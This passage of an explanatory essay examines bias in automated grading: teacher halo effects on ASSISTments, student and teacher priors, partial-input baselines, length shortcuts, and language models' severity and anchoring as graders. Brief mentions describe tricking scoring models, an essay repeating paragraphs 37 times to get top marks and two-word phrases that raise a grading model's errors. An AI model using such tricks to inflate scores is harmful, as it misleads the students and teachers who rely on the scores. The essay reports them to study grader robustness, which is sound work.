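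The effect may not always change steadily with the student's record. *A Mediocrity Trap as Symbolic Violence* (2026) reports that graders who saw students' real performance levels marked average students down but not strong ones, while made-up labels raised the scores of weak and average students. Detailed rubrics reduced the bias when graders had no information about past performance, but worsened the penalty for average students when graders had that information. A model with a single weight on the student prior could not reproduce this pattern, because it can only raise or lower grades steadily as the record improves.

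### Teachers who graded the same answers twice

Mathematics explanations on ASSISTments are much shorter than essays, so a halo effect may influence their grades less. Erickson and colleagues ran a pilot study on the platform with 14 teachers, using 125 answers to three problems from the previous month. Each teacher graded 25 randomly chosen answers by their own and other teachers' students, plus up to 10 more from their own classes. The answers had no names on them.

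The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the proportion of answers on which two graders agree and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two teachers each mark 80 out of 100 answers correct, and they agree on 74. If each had handed out their marks at random, they would still have agreed on about 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the answers. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, even though they agreed on nearly three quarters of the answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

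Agreement among the 14 teachers, measured with a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.167 on the five-point scale. If their grades were distributed like those on the platform as a whole, which are mostly 4s, chance agreement would be about 48% and actual agreement about 57%. When the researchers merged grades of 0 and 1 into one category and grades of 2 to 4 into another, kappa rose to 0.417. So some of the disagreement was between teachers who agreed on whether an answer was broadly good or bad but differed on how much credit it deserved.

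Since the teachers saw no names, their knowledge of the students can explain little of this disagreement. They applied different standards, or applied their own inconsistently, and kappa does not distinguish between the two.

Nine of the teachers had already graded some of the same answers in the normal way, with the students' names showing. Gurung and colleagues compared the two grades each teacher gave the same answer, 98 pairs in all, using a weighted kappa that counts a two-point disagreement as twice as serious as a one-point disagreement. Kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of the average difference between the two grades to the average difference expected by chance. If a teacher's two grades differed by 0.6 of a point on average and chance would give 1.2, kappa would be 0.5.

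The nine kappas ranged from 0.23 to 0.74, so some teachers agreed with their earlier grades only a little better than chance. Agreement rose when the researchers ignored one-point differences, and one teacher's kappa reached 1. Tiredness doesn't seem to generally explain such inconsistency. In a separate set of 219,189 graded answers, Gurung and colleagues found little change in the average or spread of grades as teachers worked through a pile.

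In the regrading result that Borchers and colleagues cite, the teachers gave an average of 0.163 of a point more when they could see the student's name. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.137 to 0.463, so the data are compatible with no effect or with an increase of nearly half a point.

The figures for individual teachers make the average look even less reliable. Over the 98 answers, grades for named work total 16 points more than grades for anonymous work, and 11 of those points come from one teacher. Without that teacher, the average difference is about 0.06 points. Six of the nine teachers gave higher grades to named work and three gave lower ones, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about half the time.

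Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the named grading always came first. The teachers regraded the answers about a month later, after they had moved on to other topics, and they read their own students' work mixed with other people's. No comparison group of teachers regraded named work after a month, so nobody knows how much the grades would have changed with the names left on.

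The average difference between named and anonymous grades is also a poor test of whether teachers use a student's history. A teacher who gives strong students the benefit of the doubt and marks weak students down could have an average difference of zero. It would be more informative to check whether the difference depends on the student's past results.

In interviews after the grading, all the teachers said they took the student's context into account. Several said they tried to consider effort, although they did not open the platform's detailed activity reports because this would take too long. One planned to grade anonymously in future, while others wanted to keep the names because knowing the student helped them write better feedback. These accounts are evidence of what teachers intend to do, but they don't show how much the student's context changes the grades. The teachers were also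 explaining a change in their grades that may have been partly random.

Teachers who described their motives mostly talked about encouraging students who usually struggle. Gurung and colleagues call this a halo effect too, but it moves grades away from what the student's record would predict, whereas the halo in the Chinese experiment moved them toward it. The two effects could cancel out in a model trained on both kinds of grade, so the grades could still reflect the student's history even if the model gave the student prior no weight.

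### Pseudonyms and real students

A later study at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, *Exploring the Influence of Anonymity and Prior-Performance on Teacher Grading Behavior* (2023), used random assignment to avoid some of the pilot's problems. It varied whether teachers saw a pseudonym identifying the student and whether they saw information about the student's prior performance. Neither had a significant effect on the grades.

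Some of the teachers had already graded the same answers in class, knowing who had written them, and those grades differed from the ones they gave in the study. The study suggests that considerate grading may explain the difference. But this comparison was not randomized, and it shares the pilot's weakness that teachers often change their grades when they mark the same work again.

The randomized part is the stronger evidence, but it tests only how teachers respond to the gender or ethnic background a pseudonym suggests. It doesn't test how grades are affected by what a teacher remembers about a student, such as the student staying after class to ask about negative exponents. A similar limit applies to *Examining Bias in Teacher Evaluations of Students*, a trial in which 203 teachers graded a class's assignments under randomly assigned names and showed no significant bias by gender or ethnicity.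 Such trials can detect stereotyping of students the teachers don't know, but teachers who don't stereotype might still be generous to a student they know.

Showing teachers a student's prior performance comes closer to the student prior in a scoring model, because both represent the student by a summary of past results. The null result is therefore some evidence that mathematics teachers don't change a grade just because they see a good or bad record. The Chinese teachers did change their grades, perhaps because an essay gives the grader more discretion or because the note was more prominent. Teachers may also trust a record more when they helped build it.

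ASSISTments could support a better experiment because it lets teachers hide students' names and shuffle the answers, though it shows names by default. Researchers could hide a random half of the names each time a teacher grades a class. The named and anonymous answers would then come from the same students in the same week, and the researchers could see whether showing the name helps strong or weak students more. Gurung and Heffernan (2022), in *Exploring Fairness in Automated Grading and Feedback Generation of Open-Response Math Problems*, proposed a larger study of grades given with and without names. Training one scoring model on each kind of grade would show directly whether seeing names changes teachers' grades in a way that a model can learn.

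### Comparing students who have the same teacher

Without such an experiment, researchers have to look for signs of the student's history in ordinary grades. Gurung and colleagues analysed 19,446 graded answers from 2018 to early 2020, before remote teaching began. They measured each student's past performance by the percentage of all earlier problems the student had answered correctly, and by how well the student had done on earlier parts of the same problem. A multi-part problem might ask the student to solve an equation and then explain the solution.

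They first fitted an ordinary linear regression, which treats all teachers alike. They then fitted a mixed model, which gives each teacher a separate starting level:

grade = a + uⱼ + b₁ × past percent correct + b₂ × earlier parts + other terms.

Here uⱼ is how far teacher j's grades are above or below average for students and answers with the same measured features. The other terms include the number of words, the time spent, and whether the answer used mathematical notation as well as words. The coefficients were as follows, with standard errors in parentheses.

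| Measure | All teachers alike | Separate level for each teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Past percent correct | 1.275 (0.172) | −0.150 (0.213) |
| Earlier parts of the same problem | 1.368 (0.088) | 1.305 (0.083) |

In the first model, a student who had answered 90% of past problems correctly could expect about half a point more than one who had answered 50% correctly, with the other measures equal. In the second, the expected difference was −0.06 points, which is indistinguishable from zero (95% interval about −0.23 to 0.11). The second model therefore makes a large advantage for students with good records unlikely.

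Suppose, for example, that one teacher has students with past scores of 70% and 90% and gives each an average grade of 3.5. Another has students with past scores of 40% and 60% and gives each an average of 2.5. Within each class, past scores make no difference to the grade. But because the class with higher past scores also gets higher grades, a regression that ignores the teacher has a slope of 2.3, which means it predicts almost half a point more for every extra 20 percentage points in past score.

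In Gurung and colleagues' data, the teachers' levels had a standard deviation of 0.67 of a point, and teachers with higher levels evidently had students with better records. Teachers of strong classes may mark more generously, or their students may write better explanations. The regression can't separate these two possibilities, for the same reason that grades from separate classes can't separate a teacher's severity from the students' ability.

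Gurung and colleagues conclude that teachers do not, on average, give much weight to a student's general ability. This surprised them because several teachers had said they considered it. Time spent on the answer, the measure of effort, was also no longer significant once the model accounted for differences between teachers.

However, a coefficient near zero doesn't quite show that teachers ignore the student's record. The only controls for the answer are its length and whether it contains mathematical notation. Strong students presumably write better explanations in ways these features miss, so one might expect a positive coefficient even if teachers marked without seeing names. A coefficient near zero could mean that teachers were slightly generous to weaker students, or that performance on earlier parts already accounted for most of the difference in quality.

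The measure of past performance may also be unreliable. Its correlation with performance on earlier parts of the same problem was only 0.014, which would be odd if it accurately measured students' general success in mathematics. A noisy measure of ability would have a coefficient closer to zero than ability itself would.

Performance on earlier parts still strongly predicted the grade after adjusting for the teacher. For a ten-word answer, getting all the earlier parts right was associated with a grade about 1.1 points higher than getting them all wrong. This could be a halo effect, since a teacher who has just seen a correct solution may read a vague explanation more kindly. But a student who can solve an equation is also more likely to explain it well. Only a blind assessment of the explanations could show how much of the 1.1 points came from the teachers' leniency.

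### What this means for student priors

Given these results, it is risky to infer that teachers favour strong students just because a student prior predicts teachers' grades. In the first regression, the student's record looked about as important as performance on the problem, but almost all of that apparent importance disappeared once the model compared students with the same teacher. A student prior calculated from past teacher grades is even more likely to mislead, because those grades also reflect how strict the teacher was.

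A developer who uses ASSISTments grades as labels can be confident that they contain large differences between teachers, because those differences appeared even when the names were hidden. Experiments elsewhere show that a student's reputation can affect a grade, but the evidence from ASSISTments is mixed.

A model can therefore end up with a bias that its labels don't contain. Suppose Maya and Daniel are in the same class. She has answered 90% of past problems correctly, and he has answered 50%. If they write the same explanation and have done equally well on the earlier parts, a model with the coefficients from the first regression would predict about half a point more for Maya. The grades the model learned from show no such advantage among students who share a teacher.

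## What ablations and content-only baselines can show

Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this kind of bias, so a developer has to test which inputs the model's predictions depend on. The simplest way is to train one model on the answer alone and another on history alone, then compare both with a model trained on all the inputs. Language model researchers have used such baselines widely since 2018, and their disagreements about how to interpret the results apply to grading too.

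### Baselines that see half the input

In natural language inference, a common exercise for language models, the model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves the question open. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide this. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right for 67% of the test examples in SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same thing on ten datasets and did better than always choosing the most common label on six of them.

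The clues came from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They saw a premise and had to write one sentence for each label. To contradict the premise, they often used words such as "nobody" or "no", or mentioned a cat, probably because many premises described photographs of dogs. Hypotheses that left the question open tended to be longer, because workers added plausible details.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models trained on both sentences correctly classified 93.4% of the easy examples and 72.7% of the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis.

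A history-only model is the closest equivalent in grading, since it can succeed only by predicting the grade without the answer.

### What success and failure leave open

The baseline did not support the conclusion that full models rely on the clues. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that simple models could label correctly, mostly from clues, and rewrote the premise or other context so that the correct label changed. A model that relied only on the unchanged sentence would have kept its old prediction and got the new example wrong. For seven of the eight kinds of change, the full model labeled 75% to 90% of the examples correctly. For the eighth, where an open question became a true statement, it labeled only 42% correctly.

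A baseline that predicts scores well from student and teacher history alone shows that a scoring model could do well without using the answer, but a model that has access to the answer may still use it.

A baseline that fails can also be misleading. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset in which a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis always revealed the label together, but neither did alone. Models that saw one sentence could only guess, while a model that saw both could get every label right without understanding either.

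Grades could contain a similar pattern. Suppose one teacher gives high grades to long answers and low grades to short ones, and another teacher does the opposite. If both classes write equal numbers of long and short answers, neither the teacher's identity nor the answer's length predicts the grade on its own, but the two together predict every grade. A developer who saw both baselines fail and the combined model succeed might conclude that the combined model's grades depended on content, when they depended only on length and the teacher's identity.

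Feng and colleagues found a milder version in SNLI. Their hypothesis-only model labeled 70.1% of examples correctly, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. With that noun, the model therefore solved 15% of the examples that had seemed to require the premise. A person can rarely work out the answer from one noun, so the model had probably found another clue.

### Three models, scored within each class

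Feng and colleagues describe the standard procedure for a partial-input baseline. The researcher chooses which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from the training and test examples, trains a new model from scratch, and tests it. For grading, this would mean training one model on history alone, one on the answer alone, and a third on both. All three should use the same training and test examples, and the history should include only grades given before the answer in question.

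Training each model from scratch matters. Deleting the student's record from the input of a model that has already learned to use it is quicker, but Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, point out that the model then receives an input unlike anything in its training. Its predictions may change for that reason alone. For example, if the software treats a missing student prior as zero, the model will behave as if the student had the worst possible record.

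The next step is to calculate the AUC twice, once over all pairs of answers and once over only those pairs that the same teacher graded. The second figure is necessary because a model can have a high AUC over all pairs without ranking any students within a class, as the two-teacher example showed.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The history-only model has a high pooled AUC | A model could predict these grades without the answer | Whether the combined model does so |
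| Its AUC within each class is about 0.5 | It mostly distinguishes between classes | Whether the classes differ in ability or the teachers in severity |
| The combined model beats it within each class | The answer's text improves the prediction | Whether the gain comes from meaning, length or style |
| The content-only model is weak within each class | This model predicts these grades poorly from the text | Whether the model or the grades are responsible |

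Similar accuracy can also hide large differences between two models. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied programs that examine the log of an AI agent's failed task and identify the step where it went wrong. On one dataset, GPT-4.1 and a simple classifier that saw only one step at a time were each right for 82 of 163 failures, but only 36 of these were the same. Xu and Gao therefore recommend reporting gains and losses separately:

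accuracy of full model − accuracy of baseline = G − L.

G is the share of cases that only the full model gets right, and L is the share that only the baseline gets right.

Suppose a history-only model classifies 700 of 1,000 answers correctly as high or low, and the combined model gets 720. The combined model may have corrected 20 errors and made no new ones, or it may have corrected 170 and made 150 new ones. The answers affected many more predictions in the second case than in the first, though often for the worse. Counting only the corrections would be misleading, because tossing a coin would correct about 150 of the 300 errors and spoil about 350 of the 700 correct predictions.

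### Unfamiliar teachers, students and problems

Another way to test for reliance on history is to evaluate the model on teachers who are absent from the training data. The nearest precedent, *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), examined three datasets in which a few crowd workers had written most of the examples. Adding the writer's identity to each example raised a model's accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, though one of the three gains could easily have been due to chance. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for groups of writers absent from the training data than for a random test set of the same size.

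To check whether the unfamiliar writers had written harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a writer's examples into the training data and tested the model on the rest. If the questions were simply harder, training on a few of them should not have helped much. On OpenBookQA and one other dataset, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the model had needed to learn the writer's habits. On the third dataset, accuracy hardly changed.

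The same check would work with teachers. A developer could leave some teachers out of the training data, test how well the model predicts their grades, then add a few of those grades to the training data and see how much the predictions improve. The comparison is inexact because the workers in Geva and colleagues' study wrote the text that the model processed, while teachers only grade it, so a text-only model can identify a teacher only through proxies.

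A new teacher also has no past grades, so the developer has to start the teacher prior at a default, such as the average for all teachers. The developer could then keep the model fixed and update only the prior as the teacher grades more work. Any improvement would show how much the model depends on the teacher's history.

Leaving whole students out of training tests whether a text model has learned to recognise individual writing styles, and leaving out problems tests whether it has learned which words earn credit on a particular question. Willms and Padó (2022), in *A Transformer for SAG*, trained the language model RoBERTa to grade short science answers by comparing them with a reference answer. On one dataset, its F1 score, which balances missed answers against false acceptances, was 82.2 for new answers to familiar questions, 74.1 for new questions and 72.1 for questions from a new subject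 area. They suspect that the model relies more on keywords when it has seen the question in training. A drop like this doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, because the standard for a good answer depends on the question.

### Changing the history or the answer

Baselines show what information the data contain, but finding out what a trained model uses requires changing its inputs and seeing whether its scores change.

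To test whether a model relies on the student prior, a developer could shuffle the priors among students with the same teacher and leave everything else unchanged. The developer should measure the change in both scores and accuracy, because the two can differ. In the ASSISTments regressions, a model that ignored the teacher learned to favour students with high priors, although these students didn't get better grades than their classmates. Shuffling the priors within each class would change that model's scores considerably but hardly reduce its accuracy, because the priors hadn't helped it rank classmates. A developer who measured only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the model didn't use them.

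Shuffling teacher priors between teachers tests for reliance on severity in the same way. In both cases the shuffled combinations should be plausible, since a model may behave erratically if a student with an average of 0.5 appears in an advanced class. Neither test will reveal a proxy in the text, because the text stays the same.

Researchers can also submit the same answer under two identities. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, gave ChatGPT the same third-grade essay twice, changing one word in the instructions to describe the student as White or Black. The essay got 1 out of 2 when the student was described as White and 0 when the student was described as Black. One pair doesn't show how often this happens, and a chatbot can give the same input different scores each time. A proper test would run each version many times and check whether scores differ more between the two descriptions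 than between repeated runs of the same one.

The opposite test keeps the history and changes the answer. Suppose a student with a strong record writes that 3(x + 4) equals 3x + 12 because the 3 multiplies both terms. The developer could write two new versions of this answer, one that paraphrases it and one that says the result is 3x + 4 because the 3 multiplies only the first term. The score should fall for the wrong answer but not for the paraphrase. If it falls for neither, the model is not responding to this error, perhaps because the history outweighs it. If it falls equally for both, the model may be responding to the wording.

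Writing such pairs by hand is slow, so Elazar and colleagues automated it by swapping in text from another example. When they replaced the premise with an unrelated one, a model that had predicted a connection between the two sentences should have changed its prediction. On MNLI, a more varied successor to SNLI, models did so only 47% to 82% of the time. On reading-comprehension datasets they did so more than 95% of the time, even though models that saw only the question also did well there. This is further evidence that we can't tell how the full model works from a strong baseline.

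One could test a grading model by replacing a student's answer with an answer to a different problem. A model that uses the answer should give the replacement a low score. But as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, a model can pass this kind of test with very little understanding, by checking whether the problem and the answer share words. Such a model might still give full marks to a wrong answer that uses the right vocabulary.

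Xu and Gao's experiments show how much an ordinary accuracy test can miss. In 310 of the 311 logs in one of their datasets, an AI agent had written out its reasoning at every step up to its mistake and at none afterwards. This was a side effect of how the dataset's creators had inserted the mistakes. Xu and Gao trained two models on these logs, twice each, and all four versions found the faulty step at least 99.7% of the time. When they filled in the missing reasoning, the four versions' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not trained on the logs, lost at most 9 points.

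However, the trained models rarely moved their answer to the new last step that contained reasoning, and mostly chose other steps after the mistake. A test that checked only whether answers followed the clue would therefore have found almost nothing, even though the models clearly depended on it. Likewise, a developer who swaps students' records should check both whether the scores move towards the new record and whether they still distinguish good answers from bad ones.

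### Three explanations for a weak content-only model

On ASSISTments, the answer alone predicted grades with an AUC of only 0.626, much worse than the teacher prior. Borchers and colleagues offer two compatible explanations. Teachers may grade partly on things outside the text, such as what they expected from the class. The embedding may also miss much of what teachers reward, especially when a student's reasoning is implicit or divided between words and symbols. For example, "6² × 6⁰ is 36" and "6² × 6⁰ is 3600" look almost the same, but only the first is correct.

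A third possibility is that every teacher grades on content but by a different standard. Suppose two classes are equally able, but one teacher gives high grades to the best 90% of answers and the other to the best 30%. A model that ranked every answer perfectly by quality would have an AUC of 1 in each class but only about 0.81 overall. Differences in strictness can therefore make a good content model look worse than it is. For a perfect model to fall to 0.626, the differences would have to be larger, the lenient teacher would have to have the weaker class, or the teachers would have to disagree about what makes an answer good.

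Three experiments could separate these explanations. In the first, the developer keeps the teachers' grades but uses a better text model. In the second, experts re-mark the answers to a common rubric without seeing names, and the developer trains the original text model on their marks. In the third, the developer fits the original model to each teacher's grades separately.

| Experiment | If grades depend little on content | If the model represents mathematics poorly | If teachers' standards differ |
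|---|---|---|---|
| Better text model, same grades | Little gain | Clear gain | Little gain |
| Same text model, expert marks | Clear gain | Little gain | Clear gain |
| Same text model, one teacher at a time | Little gain | Little gain | Clear gain |

The real results would probably be a mixture. A better text model may also be better at identifying teachers through proxies, so a gain is evidence about content only if it appears within classes. A larger or newer model is also not necessarily a better grader. Hardy combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short answers, and found that models built to generate text agreed with human graders less, on average, than models that process the whole answer in both directions. How hard a question was for humans to grade had no detectable effect on how well the models did.

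Mathematics teachers who didn't know the students could serve as the better reader instead, by trying to predict the original grades from the answers. If they did no better than the model, the answers would probably contain little evidence about those grades, but much better predictions would mean the model was missing evidence in the answers.

At least two experts should re-mark each answer, because a text model can't predict their marks well if they disagree. Fitting a separate model to each teacher is cheaper than re-marking but needs many grades per teacher. Borchers and colleagues' sample has fewer grades per teacher, on average, than there are numbers in each embedding, so one shared model with small adjustments for each teacher would be safer.

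### Length as a test case

Answer length is the best-studied shortcut in automated grading, partly because researchers can change an answer's length without changing its meaning. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tried to trick an automated essay scorer. The most successful essay repeated the same paragraphs 37 times. It got the highest possible score from the program and the lowest from a human reader.

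Human grades also rise with length. *Predicting Short Response Ratings with Non-Content Related Features* uses 7,065 mathematics answers that experts marked to detailed rubrics. On scales that ran from 0 to 3 or 4, scores rose on average by about 0.01 points per extra word, or 0.2 points for 20 words. Answers that included a phrase common in top-scoring answers scored about 0.7 points higher. Condor warns that these associations are not causal. A longer answer may score higher because it explains more, and a common phrase may be common because it is correct. A developer who had answers re-marked to a rubric would therefore still get labels that are related to length.

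Willms and Padó tested how their model responds to length by repeating students' answers. When each answer appeared three times in a row, the model's accuracy on incorrect answers fell by 23 to 31 percentage points, because it accepted many that it had previously rejected. They also generated strings of random words from the test vocabulary. The model rejected over 95% of the short strings, but accepted 57% of the long ones on one dataset and 67% on the other.

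But the same model also used content. When Willms and Padó shuffled the words and removed those that weren't nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs, accuracy on correct answers fell by 13 to 51 points. Replacing the deleted words with dashes to preserve the answers' length made little difference. A model can therefore pass a test of whether it uses content and still rely on a serious shortcut.

Willms and Padó describe another attack, by Filighera and colleagues, who found two-word phrases that raised a grading model's error rate by roughly 130% to 160% when placed in front of incorrect answers. The phrases worked mainly on answers that already resembled a correct one.

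### Penalising a shortcut during training

Gao and colleagues tried to reduce reliance on length while training the model. They used recordings of English learners from Speak & Improve, an online practice platform, which human examiners had scored from 1 to 6. One model used automatic transcripts and another used the audio. A third, the general language model Qwen2.5-72B, scored the transcripts without training on the task. They counted a model as using a shortcut if its scores correlated much more strongly with a proxy than the human scores did. They measured this with rank correlation, which depends on the order of the scores but not on the distances between them.

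| Scores | Correlation with human scores | With word count | With speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examiners | 1 | 0.659 | 0.450 |
| Transcript model | 0.758 | 0.872 | not reported |
| Audio model | 0.612 | 0.780 | 0.705 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.755 | 0.733 | not reported |

Both trained models meet the criterion. Qwen was about as accurate as the transcript model, but its scores correlated much less strongly with word count. Gao and colleagues attribute this weaker correlation to Qwen not having been trained on these scores.

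They then replaced the usual squared error with

L = −ρ(ŷ, y) + λρ(ŷ, z),

where ρ is the rank correlation, ŷ the model's scores, y the human scores and z the proxy. The first term rewards the model for ordering the answers as the examiners did. The second penalises it for ordering them by length, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Ranks change in jumps, which makes them unsuitable for ordinary training methods, so the researchers used a smooth approximation.

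The transcript model's correlation with word count fell to the human level when λ was about 0.13, and the audio model's correlation with speaking time did so at about 0.17. The models' correlation with an unrelated feature, the speech recogniser's confidence in its transcript, stayed largely unchanged until λ was much higher. Gao and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy when the correlations matched the human level as minimal in general and moderate for the audio model, but show it only in graphs. Accuracy fell more sharply with a larger λ. They suggest that a testing organisation might accept this larger loss to discourage candidates from padding their answers.

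The criterion has a weakness, because an imperfect model will often meet it even if it gives length no more weight than the evidence justifies. Suppose a model minimizes squared error as well as its inputs allow, and the proxy can be calculated from those inputs. Its scores then have the same covariance with the proxy as the human scores do, but they vary less, so

correlation(ŷ, z) = correlation(y, z) / correlation(ŷ, y).

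This is exact for ordinary correlations and should be roughly right for ranks. For the transcript model it gives 0.659/0.758, or 0.87, close to the observed 0.872. The excess is therefore about the size expected from a model that uses length efficiently but misses other qualities that examiners reward. A candidate could still exploit the excess, but it doesn't show that training gave length too much weight as a predictor.

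### From length to history

The penalty requires only one number per answer, and that number doesn't have to be an input to the model, so a developer could replace word count with a teacher or student prior. This could reduce even a blinded model's reliance on proxies for history in the text. Gao and colleagues tested the penalty only on length and speaking time, and there are reasons to doubt that it would work as well on history.

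One reason is that the right level of correlation is unknown. Gao and colleagues use the examiners' scores as the benchmark for length. The equivalent benchmark for history would be the class teachers' grades, which may reflect severity or favouritism. Aiming for zero correlation would also be wrong, because students with strong records usually write better answers. A better target would be the correlation between the prior and experts' blind marks, which again requires re-marking a sample.

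The penalty also changes what the model learns. If there are no ties, minimizing L amounts to matching the human ranks minus λ times the proxy's ranks. Suppose λ is 0.13 and an answer ranks 80th out of 100 in the human scores, with higher ranks being better. Its target is 68.3 if it ranks 90th for length and 78.7 if it ranks 10th. If the proxy were the student prior instead, the model would learn to score an answer from a student with a strong record lower than an equally good answer from a student with a weak one.

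A text-only model doesn't receive the record, so the penalty would make it lower its scores for whatever strong students tend to write, including clear explanations. With the teacher prior, the penalty would act like partly subtracting the teacher's average and would have the same drawback. If the prior is a declared input, the developer can leave it out and retrain the model, so the penalty is worth considering only when the model infers history from something else.

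## Whether language models used as graders avoid the problem

A simple way to keep a school's grading habits out of a scoring model is to avoid training it on the school's grades. A teacher can instead give a general language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, a question, a rubric and a student's answer, and ask for a score. The model has learned from a large amount of text, but it was not trained on the grades of Teachers A and B, so it has had no chance to learn that A is lenient. If its prompt, meaning everything it receives before it responds, contains nothing about the student or the teacher, it can use their history only through clues in the answer or the task.

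### Grading against an official answer

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, August 2026) tested how much a score depends on which model gives it. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each ran at three levels of reasoning effort, making six judges. All six answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, then graded all the answers three times, using whatever scoring guidance the examiners had published. Which answer was graded explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and which judge graded it explained 0.2%. The rest came from judges disagreeing about particular answers.

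The 95.6% includes differences between easy and hard questions, because each answer is one model's response to one question. A bigger limitation is that language models wrote all the answers, so there were no student records for a judge to infer from the writing. No human marked the answers either, so the study can't show whether a teacher would have agreed with the judges, although the judges agreed with each other.

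Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and measured reliability, here the share of the variance in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than between judges. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 when the judges had the official answer but no marking criteria. When Lin removed the official answer too, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. Scores on a mathematics question still separated good answers from bad ones, presumably because the judges could solve it themselves, but the spread of scores shrank to about a third on questions where judges could check answers only against the official one.

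A study of real students' work also found that the reference solution matters. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken and two people had graded independently. Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, marked an average of 1.78 points too low out of 35 with the reference solution and 3.30 points too high without it. Removing the grading guidelines or the breakdown of marks hardly changed its accuracy.

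These results are encouraging for short mathematics explanations, which usually have a correct answer that a model can be given or can work out. They are less encouraging for essays. In Lin's study, the six writers' essays got almost the same scores even with a detailed rubric. Without human marks, Lin couldn't tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't distinguish them.

### Severity without a teacher

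A language model that has never seen a teacher's grades can still be strict or lenient. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian students' practice essays for a national exam, each three times. The judge accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores, compared with 0.2% in Lin's study. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 below them. Yet the models' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a school that chose a model by correlation would not notice the difference in severity.

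Trained people can be much more consistent than this. On four sets of English essays, the average scores of the two human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15% to 33%. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because there were eleven models and only two human raters for each essay. After allowing for this, Sunkavalli estimates that severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as among the human raters. Lin's judges probably agreed more because many of the questions had official answers and the judges came from only two model families.

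Some teachers grade more harshly than others, which can put their classes at a disadvantage. A school avoids this if it uses the same model for everyone, but the model's severity can change when the supplier updates it. Sunkavalli found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score on the same essays by 133 points. A student graded before and after the update would seem to have got worse, and combining the two sets of scores in one record would be misleading.

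The grading procedure can matter as much as the model. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes exams that students take by chatting with a language model. When Claude Fable 5 regraded 40 of them, it gave exactly the same grade as the original system only 35% of the time. GPT-5.2 had produced the original grades, but it also matched only about a third of them when it regraded the exams using the same procedure as Claude. The two models' regrades agreed on 65% of the exams.

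Calibration corrects a model's severity by comparing its scores with human scores for a sample of essays and adjusting for the average difference. In Sunkavalli's study, calibrating with 100 essays reduced the models' typical error from 191 points to 160. But the correction makes the model as strict as the people who graded the sample, so if Teacher B graded all 100 essays, the model's scores will reflect B's severity.

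A developer can also accidentally fit a grader to particular teachers, even without training the model, by trying several prompts and keeping the one that best matches those teachers' past grades. Habibullah and colleagues added a short preamble telling models to be harsh, give the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit to work that didn't run correctly. On a computer vision exam, this raised the average error of 14 of 17 openly available models to at least 8 points out of 35, and three of them gave almost everyone zero. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 became less accurate but still graded usefully. On a machine learning exam, the same preamble brought seven of the 17 models closer to the human grades, because they had been too generous without it.

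### An earlier score in the prompt

Grading software can also put a student's history in the prompt, for example by including the previous score when a student resubmits a revised essay. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether such a score affects the next one. They used 20 fixed texts, including summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote all of them, so none was student work.

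Eight models rated each text from 0 to 5 under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. In the second, it also described the text as a revision. In the third, it added an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers picked at random from values below 4. They repeated each combination 100 times at four temperature settings, which control how much a model's output varies. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 produced a usable score.

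The table compares the third condition with the first. A text counts as accepted if it scores at least 4.

| Model | Change in score (95% interval) | Change in acceptance, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 (−1.14 to −0.25) | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 (−0.46 to −0.36) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 (−0.33 to −0.22) | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 (−0.30 to −0.21) | −3.1 |
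| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.15) | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 (−0.13 to 0.00) | −5.7 |
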